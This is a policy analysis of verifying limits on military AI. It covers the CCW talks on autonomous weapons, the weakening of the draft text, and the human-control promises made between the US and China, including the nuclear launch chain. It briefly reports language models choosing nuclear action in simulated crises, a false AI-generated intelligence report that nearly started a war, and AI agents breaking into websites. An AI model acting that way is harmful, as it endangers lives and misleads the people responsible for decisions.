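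The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. The group decides by consensus, so one government could block the whole report. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned in August that without a deal the process "risks imploding". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes deep disagreement over transfer controls, which also divided the negotiators in 2001.

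### Counting 128 agreements

Weak oversight is common in arms control. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how anyone checked compliance. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, and four grades:

- *Verified compliance*: an independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
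- *Demonstrated compliance*: states report on themselves, and nobody checks.
- *Consultation*: states can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
- *None*: the agreement has no oversight at all.

The lowest grade had the most agreements, about fifty, or nearly 40 percent. Of the agreements with independent verification, seventeen date from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has since expired.

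The count is good evidence that governments often accept limits without inspection, and that they have created few new inspection systems since the 1990s. It is weaker evidence that verification has declined. The OPCW did most of its work after 2000, and dozens of states accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol in the same period. A count by date of agreement leaves out this growth. It also gives a minor regional accord the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and does not measure whether states kept their promises.

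The grading also calls for caution because Wan and colleagues produced the analysis at a two-day research event. They list the SALT treaties of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that those treaties relied on each side's own intelligence. The INF Treaty, also on the list, used American and Soviet inspectors rather than an independent body. These examples raise doubts about how consistently Wan and colleagues applied their top grade.

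Wan and colleagues conclude that independent verification requires both sides to trust each other when they feel vulnerable. The count does not test this explanation. The INF Treaty fits it only partly, since Washington and Moscow wanted inspectors because they did not trust each other.

### When a ban works

Lamberth and Scharre think the success of a limit on a weapon depends on *desirability*, whether states want the limit, and *feasibility*, whether they can make it work. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against how inhumane, indiscriminate or destabilising states consider it. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can obey it, whether they can verify that others do, and how many countries must take part.

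Their main example compares nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but states have completely banned only chemical weapons, because nuclear weapons have irreplaceable political value. Biological weapons are also a poor tool for most armies because they act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that uses them.

This helps to explain how the biological ban has lasted without inspectors. CBW Events acknowledges that the ban is institutionally weak but argues that it has had an "underlying success", since biological weapons did not spread as widely as many experts feared. The convention probably contributed by making them disreputable. But most governments did not much want these weapons anyway, and the convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which did want them.

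Accidents can also make restraint less feasible. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German aircraft flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint soon collapsed. Military AI could produce similar accidents, because software may fail in ways that its operators did not expect and an enemy might mistake for a deliberate violation.

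### Which ban military AI resembles

| Feature | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | Usually tonnes | Kilograms, grown from a small sample | One file, with unlimited copies |
| Ordinary uses | Many ingredients, few finished agents | Most germs and equipment | Most chips and models |
| Places to inspect | Mainly industrial plants | Many small laboratories | Few sites for the largest training runs, countless sites for use |
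| Time needed to hide a breach | Often days, with traces left behind | Hours or days | Minutes |
| Evidence after use | Chemical traces | An outbreak that may look natural | Damage that looks the same without AI |
| Secrets at risk | Industrial processes | Strains and gaps in defences | Model weights, tactics and weaknesses |
| Military value | Low against protected troops | Low for most armies | High, in the view of many militaries |
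| Rule | Complete ban | Complete ban | No general ban |

Military AI resembles biological weapons more closely than chemical ones. A model, like a germ, is easy to multiply, and the party being inspected could remove it before inspectors arrived. Wan and colleagues also draw this parallel, and add that the major powers that blocked the 2001 protocol now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons, although only the United States rejected the protocol outright.

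Evidence from an AI-assisted attack would be even harder to interpret than a suspicious outbreak. Wan and colleagues describe the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed 168 people according to Iranian authorities. They cite a *Military Times* investigation that traced the likely cause to outdated data in Maven, a Pentagon targeting system. The wreckage can help identify the missile, but it cannot show whether an officer checked the target or accepted what the software proposed. To find that out, investigators would need the Pentagon's internal records, whereas the Sverdlovsk researchers could reach their conclusion from the victims' movements and the weather.

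The largest training runs are an exception because they use facilities that are more like chemical plants. Governments could sort data centres into something like schedules, require the owners of the largest to declare them, and send inspectors to a sample. Governments would have to revise the thresholds more often than the OPCW revises its lists, which have changed little since 1993.

AI differs from both biological and chemical weapons in its military value, so the long survival of the biological ban is poor evidence that an unverified promise about military AI would last. Lamberth and Scharre note that states may find it easier to ban a weapon before their armies depend on it. It is largely too late to do that for targeting software such as Maven, but governments could still restrict uses that armies have not yet adopted.

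## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a binding rule, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years. Most of the public argument is about whether the talks should produce a treaty, but a treaty based on the drafts so far would have no inspectors. Each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own accidents.

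### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. States adopted it in 1980 as a framework and put the rules in separate protocols. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. None of them provides for inspections, so a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons could be legally binding without giving anyone the right to check compliance.

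The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, and Khaama Press notes that a single objection can block a new measure. Frustrated governments have twice written treaties elsewhere as a result, on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. Many still prefer the convention because the main military powers belong to it. South Africa wants treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons and India wants further discussion, but at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 both warned against starting a parallel process, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

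The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then created a Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that they endorsed the group's guiding principles in 2019. One principle is that *international humanitarian law*, the law on conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions when they attack. In 2023 the group added that states should limit which targets such weapons can engage and for how long, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023).

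Russia considers existing law sufficient, but other governments have long disagreed. In statements that Human Rights Watch (2021) collected, the Philippines called existing norms "ill-equipped" for the changing nature of warfare, and Ecuador said it was unclear how humanitarian law applied to autonomous weapons.

In late 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of his text, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group that follows the talks. By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 such states, 66 of them parties to the convention.

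### What each state would check for itself

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, has five parts. Part I describes the weapons and Part II restates existing law. Part III prohibits the use of systems that cannot comply with that law, including any whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and lists ways to provide it. Commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement.

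An outsider could check some of these measures. For example, a technician with access to the weapon might confirm that it stops attacking outside a set area. But the draft gives no outsider that access.

Part IV calls for *legal reviews*, in which each state's own lawyers decide whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. It encourages states to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily, bearing in mind national security and commercial secrecy. A government could therefore describe how it conducts reviews without sharing the results. Part V requires "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law, but names no one outside the state to receive the reports.

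These provisions are still useful to an honest government, which may discover through its own review that a weapon is unreliable, but its rivals learn almost nothing from them.

The text became weaker in the last week of talks. On 3 September 2026, Mr in den Bosch deleted a clause against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that armies could not use lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. The clause mattered for verification because it covered possession, and inspectors can visit a stockpile in peacetime. The remaining prohibitions mostly concern use in war, when few states would admit an inspector.

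The group adopted its final report late the next day. The table compares the December draft with what the chair and delegations said about the later changes.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Systems with effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Brazil said the final text fell short of recognising the prohibition |
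| Legal review of new weapons | Each state reviews its own | Kept; Türkiye said each state would follow its own obligations |
| Review of modified weapons | Each state reviews significant changes | The United States and France said this needed more work |
| Changes that a weapon makes to its own mission | States should prevent significant ones | France said the limits needed more discussion |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Not mentioned in these words | In the July draft, but removed from the final text, according to Brazil and Cuba |
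| Investigation of incidents | Each state must have internal mechanisms | Apparently shortened |

The last entry is uncertain because in den Bosch identified the paragraph only by number. He said it now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Its place in the text suggests it was the clause on incidents.

Losing *traceability* may be the most damaging change for anyone who wants to check compliance later. Traceability means being able to reconstruct what a weapon did and why, which usually requires records. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, had urged states to keep it. Brazil complained that every earlier version had included such language. That was an overstatement, because the July draft used those words but the December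 draft did not.

Whether a modified weapon needs a new legal review is unresolved and nearly as important. If software updates do not trigger a new review, a state can approve a weapon and then use a rather different version of it in war.

According to the transcript of the preparatory meeting, France listed "verification measures" among the report's contents. The phrase is probably a loose translation or a reference to testing. In den Bosch's own summary of the report mentioned no such measures, and no other delegation appears to have noticed any.

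### What a weapon can do, and what it is for

On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch read out how the group had understood its description of an autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, he ruled that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description and that a system's intended purpose and primary function are irrelevant. The group had considered wording on both but had not adopted it.

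Suppose a drone has one mode in which an operator approves every strike and another in which the software attacks by itself. Under the chair's ruling, the drone is an autonomous weapon even if its owner promises never to use the second mode. If the classification depended on purpose, the owner could call the drone remotely piloted and the second mode an emergency backup.

This makes an inspector's job easier, because tests can provide evidence of what a drone can do but cannot reveal what its designers intended. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has the weakness of depending on intent, since it bans only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

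The chair also distinguished between a weapon directed at a particular formation that soldiers have identified and one that chooses its own target from a class, such as tanks. A weapon that can choose within a class falls under the description. An inspector could test for this too, by giving the weapon a class of targets and seeing whether it selects a target from it.

The ruling is only the chair's record of an understanding, although Colombia wants future work to build on it. The bigger problem is that the text restricts autonomous weapons without banning them, so having the capability is not a violation. An inspector who proved that a drone could select its own targets would have shown only that the rules applied to it. Proving a violation would require evidence of how commanders used the drone, such as their orders, the limits they set and the weapon's records.

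Türkiye, a major exporter of drones, opposed any reading of the report that would give access to such evidence. Its delegate told the same session that nothing in the report required states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". She added that references to control did not mean constant human supervision, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. This was one government's interpretation, but no delegation challenged it in that session, and it is consistent with the December draft's language on protecting commercial secrets.

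An inspector can learn a good deal about a weapon by watching how it behaves, without reading its code. The text gives no right to observe weapons this way either.

### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

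The conference did not agree to this. A News reports that the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it is due to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

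Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. But according to A News, she was also disappointed that procedural disputes had prevented the conference from reviewing how parties were implementing the convention. The forum is an unpromising place to design inspections because it could not hold a routine discussion of compliance with its existing rules.

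The United States had asked in September for a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings and smaller groups for legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons, as a confidence-building measure. The exchange could reveal more than states disclose now, although each government would choose what to share. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, which left its position vague.

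The Red Cross wanted negotiations in 2027 and two additions to the text. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It would rule out attacks on objects such as a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. The bus can be a lawful target while it carries them, but an autonomous weapon might strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

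The second addition would also make violations easier to recognise. If an autonomous weapon hit a bus, investigators could tell from the target that someone had broken the rule, without having to reconstruct what the commander knew. They would still have to prove that the weapon had been operating autonomously.

After the conference the Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

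Accounts differ on who was responsible. The Ukrainian site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stronger limits and dragged out the talks, while the United States merely did not support binding rules. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposed approach. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press, says that campaigners blamed Russia and the United States.

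According to these reports, the United States and Russia both resisted a binding commitment, but the reports don't show whether either would have blocked the proposal alone. Consensus decisions leave no record of votes, and according to Stop Killer Robots, the parties excluded observers from many of the discussions. A government that opposed the proposal could also stay quiet if it knew that another would object.

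Estimates of support for binding rules at the conference vary less. Reuters put the number at around 100 countries, The Guardian at more than 100 and Stop Killer Robots at more than 95.

### Promises outside the convention

Governments have also made voluntary commitments that cover military AI more broadly. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published a revised version that November. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration says states should conduct legal reviews, train the people who use military AI, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. It also says senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses.

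The declaration is not legally binding and includes no method of verification. The February version also called for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the November version omitted this. Most of the remaining measures are ones a careful army would want for its own protection.

The international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same month as the declaration. The third took place in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The text it produced affirmed the need for human oversight and called for risk assessments, thorough testing and transparency about how armies use AI to make decisions. Fewer than half of the countries represented signed it, and the United States and China declined, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). The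 United States had signed earlier REAIM commitments.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which two parties would both benefit from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Suppose two rival states each get 3 points if neither arms and 1 if both do. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and get 1 instead of 3.

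As with the INF missiles, a high enough chance of detection would remove the temptation to cheat. If the rival responded in kind to any cheating it detected, a state caught cheating would get a payoff of 1 instead of 4, and restraint would be the better choice once the chance of detection exceeded one in three. The REAIM text contained no measures to raise that chance.

However, the dilemma only partly explains the refusals. Human oversight may slow an army down, and transparency may help an enemy, so a state could lose by accepting them when its rivals don't. But testing makes weapons more reliable whatever the enemy does, so the dilemma doesn't explain refusing it. The Trump administration's general opposition to international control of AI probably also explains some of the American refusal.

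The UN General Assembly can act without consensus, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI are only recommendations. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour and Russia against. The Conversation reports that by late 2025 the United States had joined Russia in opposing two resolutions on military AI. Both passed easily in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

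The same committee approved another resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026. The Red Cross says that 163 states used it to call for the negotiation of an instrument. That count differs from the number of states that backed binding rules in Geneva a month later. All 193 UN members can vote in the committee, including dozens that do not belong to the CCW. An "instrument" also need not be a treaty, so some governments may have voted for the resolution without wanting to be bound.

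### Whether an unverified treaty is worth having

Supporters of a treaty think that, even without inspectors, it could change behaviour by making a weapon disreputable. A ban gives officers a reason to refuse the weapon, parliaments a reason not to fund it, and companies a reason to stop making it. India's delegate warned in September against stigmatising emerging technologies, which suggests that at least one government expects stigma to have some effect.

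Their best evidence comes from cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode at first and kill civilians later. The CCW parties could not agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing governments to write one outside the CCW, in what became known as the Oslo Process. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which entered into force in 2010.

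The treaty has no inspectors. Members report on their stockpiles every year, and a member that doubts another's compliance can ask for an explanation through the UN secretary-general. Even so, by the end of 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, nearly 1.5 million munitions. The treaty may also have influenced countries that had not joined, such as the United States. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them.

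Critics reply that such a treaty restrains only conscientious countries. Russia never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions and has used the weapons extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine, which also never joined, has used them too, and the United States began supplying it from American stocks in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025 because it feared Russia and wanted the weapons available.

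The ban on anti-personnel mines, which also works without routine inspections, has been weakened more. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all withdrew between December 2025 and February 2026. They left because Russia, a dangerous neighbour to all five, never joined that treaty either. Better verification would not have kept them in, because they did not need inspectors to know what Russia was doing.

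On this evidence, the critics are largely right about states that expect to fight an enemy outside the treaty. But they are wrong that the Oslo Process achieved nothing, because members destroyed munitions, many of which they might have kept if they had waited for Russia and the United States to agree.

The example applies only partly to autonomous weapons. Cluster bomblets leave distinctive remains that independent researchers can photograph and often identify by type. Stigma depends on such evidence, because people must know who used a weapon before they can condemn the user. Wreckage might show that a drone could have attacked by itself, which is another reason the chair's ruling on capability is helpful. But as with the missile at Minab, it would rarely show whether a person or software chose the target.

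Singapore raised a different objection in September. It shares the hope for binding rules, but argued that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons did not join. This is a strong argument against expecting a treaty to restrain those states, but a weaker one against a treaty for other states, since autonomous weapons are likely to spread. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could acquire them, and transfer rules agreed by a hundred countries might slow that down. The chair deleted the clause on transfer, among others.

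How much verification a treaty needs depends on what states must give up. The elements agreed in September mostly restate duties that armies already claim to accept, so a government would lose little by following them while its rival cheated. It could safely sign without inspectors, but the treaty would restrain very little. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be much more restrictive, and a government that expected to face swarms of such weapons would want good evidence that its enemy had none before it gave up its own.

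States at the Geneva talks are still arguing about whether to have a treaty at all. They have not reached the question of whether a verification system is good enough, which was the dispute over the biological weapons protocol in 2001. Governments that want a treaty could try the General Assembly, as Stop Killer Robots has suggested, where a majority could open negotiations over American and Russian objections. The resulting rules would probably be stronger, but any inspectors would have no right to enter the United States or Russia unless those countries later joined the treaty.

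## The United States and China on human control of military AI

Agreements reached in Geneva or at the General Assembly will restrain the American and Chinese armed forces only if their governments accept them. Since 2024 both countries' leaders have also made promises about AI directly to each other. These promises have widened from nuclear weapons to any "major" military operation, but they have become less formal. The White House put the first in writing, while the public learned of the latest through a television interview.

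### Three agreements and five accounts

The wording differs between the two governments and from one meeting to the next. War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defence policy, quotes the 2024 agreement and China's account of the September 2026 summit in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on that summit. For the Shenzhen meeting, the main accounts are an interview with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a summary by China's state news agency, Xinhua. In the American texts, "SI" means super intelligence.

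| Meeting | Account | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | White House | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Washington, September 2026 | White House | A dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI"; also "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |
| Washington, September 2026 | Chinese government | "AI must be kept under human control" |
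| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Bessent, the next day | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"; the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"; "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Xinhua | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |

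Bessent described three promises, apparently as a single agreement, but they differ in scope. The first covers every military decision that software makes, while the second bars autonomy only in major actions. The third requires a person only at the start of a major operation, so a general could approve an offensive and let software decide on the thousands of strikes that followed.

Xinhua's summary contains none of the three. It describes Xi speaking about the security risks of AI in general and does not mention military action. Xi may still have agreed to what Bessent described, since governments choose what to publish from private talks. But an American official who wanted to hold Beijing to the military clause could cite only an American account.

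No joint text on AI has emerged. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

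Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody had announced their content or a date for negotiating them. The statement was still a change for Trump, who had written before the September summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have 'responsibility to ensure AI development'*.

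It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later the governments still had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Public reports do not establish that officials then held a session. The governments may count the leaders' meeting as the November session, although it lasted only about an hour and covered many other subjects.

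Treasury and trade officials have led much of this work. That suits discussions of model testing and cyber incidents, but neither government has said who would turn a promise about military operations into orders for its armed forces.

### "Major" and "involved"

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

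"Major" could refer to the weapon, the number of strikes, the target or the likely consequences, and the choice affects which operations count. Firing a single missile at an aircraft carrier could start a large war. A thousand drones that each attack one truck may amount to an offensive, although no single attack is major. A cyberattack could cut off a city's electricity without anyone firing a weapon.

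"Involved" is just as vague. It could mean anything from an officer switching the system on that morning to real human control over each strike. Suppose software proposes 600 targets a day and one officer is always on duty to approve them. The officer has 2.4 minutes for each target. If the software proposes 6,000, the officer is still involved but has only about 14 seconds for each.

It is unclear which systems the promise covers. China's foreign ministry said it respects the American term "super intelligence" (Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*), but Chinese officials still refer to AI. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can automatically track and shoot at incoming missiles. Few people would call the computers that control these guns super intelligent, and the two governments have not said whether the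 promise applies to such systems.

To check the strongest reading of "involved", an outsider would need a record of each decision, including what the officer saw and for how long. The outsider would also need some assurance that no records had been left out or altered. Tamper-evident logs might help rule out alterations. But the same records would reveal how quickly an army finds targets and what its sensors miss. The transparency-security trade-off is severe here because most of these decisions would occur during a war. The weakest reading would be easier to check, but doing so would have little value.

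In September, American and Chinese experts proposed a shared definition of human control. The two governments could agree on a definition without admitting inspectors, and that would reveal much less than inspections would.

### The rules and programmes that already exist

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. An American commander could therefore launch a swarm of drones that chose its own targets and still comply with both the directive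 and Bessent's third formula.

The Pentagon wants many more such systems. On 30 September 2026, four days after the Washington summit ended, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that the command, under a four-star officer, will build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed forces. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* adds that it will have powers like those of a separate armed service and that two interim leaders will run the project in its first year. The reported parts of Hegseth's speech covered speed, cost and numbers but not human control.

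The new command does not contradict the promise in Shenzhen, since people could still approve every major operation. But it will probably increase the number of decisions that don't count as "major", however that term is defined. Congress could set a firmer rule. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI, but neither has passed (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

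China has not published a comparable directive, so outsiders know its policy mostly from diplomatic papers. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It defined these partly as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, so the ban would not cover almost any weapon with an off switch. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China was more cautious and warned of strategic miscalculation and escalation.

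The Chinese military is trying to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA. Liao thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese scholars call the possible result a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar". Both terms describe combat too fast for people to control, in which each side gives up human control for fear that the other already has.

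### From a missile warning to a launch

Nuclear launch is the one action everyone would call major, and AI could be used at any point in the process that ends in a launch.

1. *Warning.* Satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and radars on the ground pick up the missiles later. AI could search the data for launches. Foreign satellites can photograph the radar stations but not the software.
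2. *Assessment.* Officers decide whether the warning is real. AI could combine the sensor data with intelligence reports and estimate the probability of an attack. An outsider would see nothing.
3. *Advice.* Commanders present the leader with options. A language model could draft or rank them. A leak or a published contract might reveal that the model exists, but not how much the leader relies on it.
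4. *Order.* The leader chooses, and a command centre sends coded instructions to the forces. AI could in principle issue them. Foreign intelligence services might notice unusual radio traffic, but nothing in an encrypted signal shows whether a person authorised it.
5. *Release.* Crews confirm that the order is genuine and launch. Software could replace them. Foreign satellites would detect the launch almost at once, when it would be too late to complain about a broken promise.

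The 2024 statement covers "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, which means the order and perhaps the release. A leader who had ten minutes to decide and relied on an AI-generated warning and list of options would still be complying with the statement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had gone further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. That promise is better, but outsiders would find it even harder to verify.

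Machine learning is poorly suited to early warning because, as CNAS explains, it needs large amounts of data and nuclear attacks are extremely rare. Developers would have to train the systems largely on simulations. Because attacks are so rare, most alarms can be false even when a system is accurate. Suppose a system checks for an attack every minute and gives a false alarm in one check out of a million. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the system would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. If the chance of an attack in a given year is one in a thousand, only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

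Requiring a second sensor to confirm an alarm would almost eliminate false alarms, but only if the two sensors fail independently. An AI model that interpreted the data from both could misread both in the same way.

People have caught such errors before. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike would involve far more. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had probably misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket engines. An officer in Petrov's position today, with a high-confidence AI assessment and less time to think, might not overrule it.

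AI can also distort the later steps. Language models have sometimes chosen nuclear action in simulated crises. War on the Rocks describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran.

Outsiders can miss even a drastic change to nuclear command. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed. The public learned of it only in the 1990s, when people who had worked in the Soviet programme talked about it. If a system with its own bunker and command rockets could stay secret for years, other countries would have little chance of noticing new software on an existing computer.

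### Hotlines and other confidence-building measures

War on the Rocks treats the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, because they do not limit either country's AI and include no verification or enforcement. The case for them rests on Cold War precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstandings. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their ships at sea. In 1987 they created centres to exchange notifications about nuclear risks, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber crises. Although the rivals distrusted each other, they found these measures useful and revealed very few secrets through them.

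Setting up an AI incident channel takes more preparation than setting up a telephone line. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know of. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and find technical staff to handle the notifications. Triolo expects one trigger for notification to be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests notification when an incident causes serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks that both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command.

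EconoTimes reported that, as of mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel, what they would report or what either government should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

An alert would itself be an unverified statement. If a Chinese AI agent disabled an American port and Beijing reported an accident, it would be saying the same thing a deliberate attacker would say. Washington would have more reason to believe the message if it included details American engineers could check, such as the addresses the agent was using and a way to block it, and if the attack then stopped.

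The examples from Triolo and Chan also mostly concern civilian systems. An army whose targeting software failed would have strong reasons to keep quiet about it. A memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries may be more relevant to weapons. The governments agreed in September to sign one, according to China's account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

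Confidence-building measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. China has also left American calls unanswered at tense moments, as in February 2023, when it declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The AI channel could fail in the same way when the two governments most need it.

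War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. But if China answered routine test messages for two years and then stopped, American officials would know that something had changed.

### Would China cheat?

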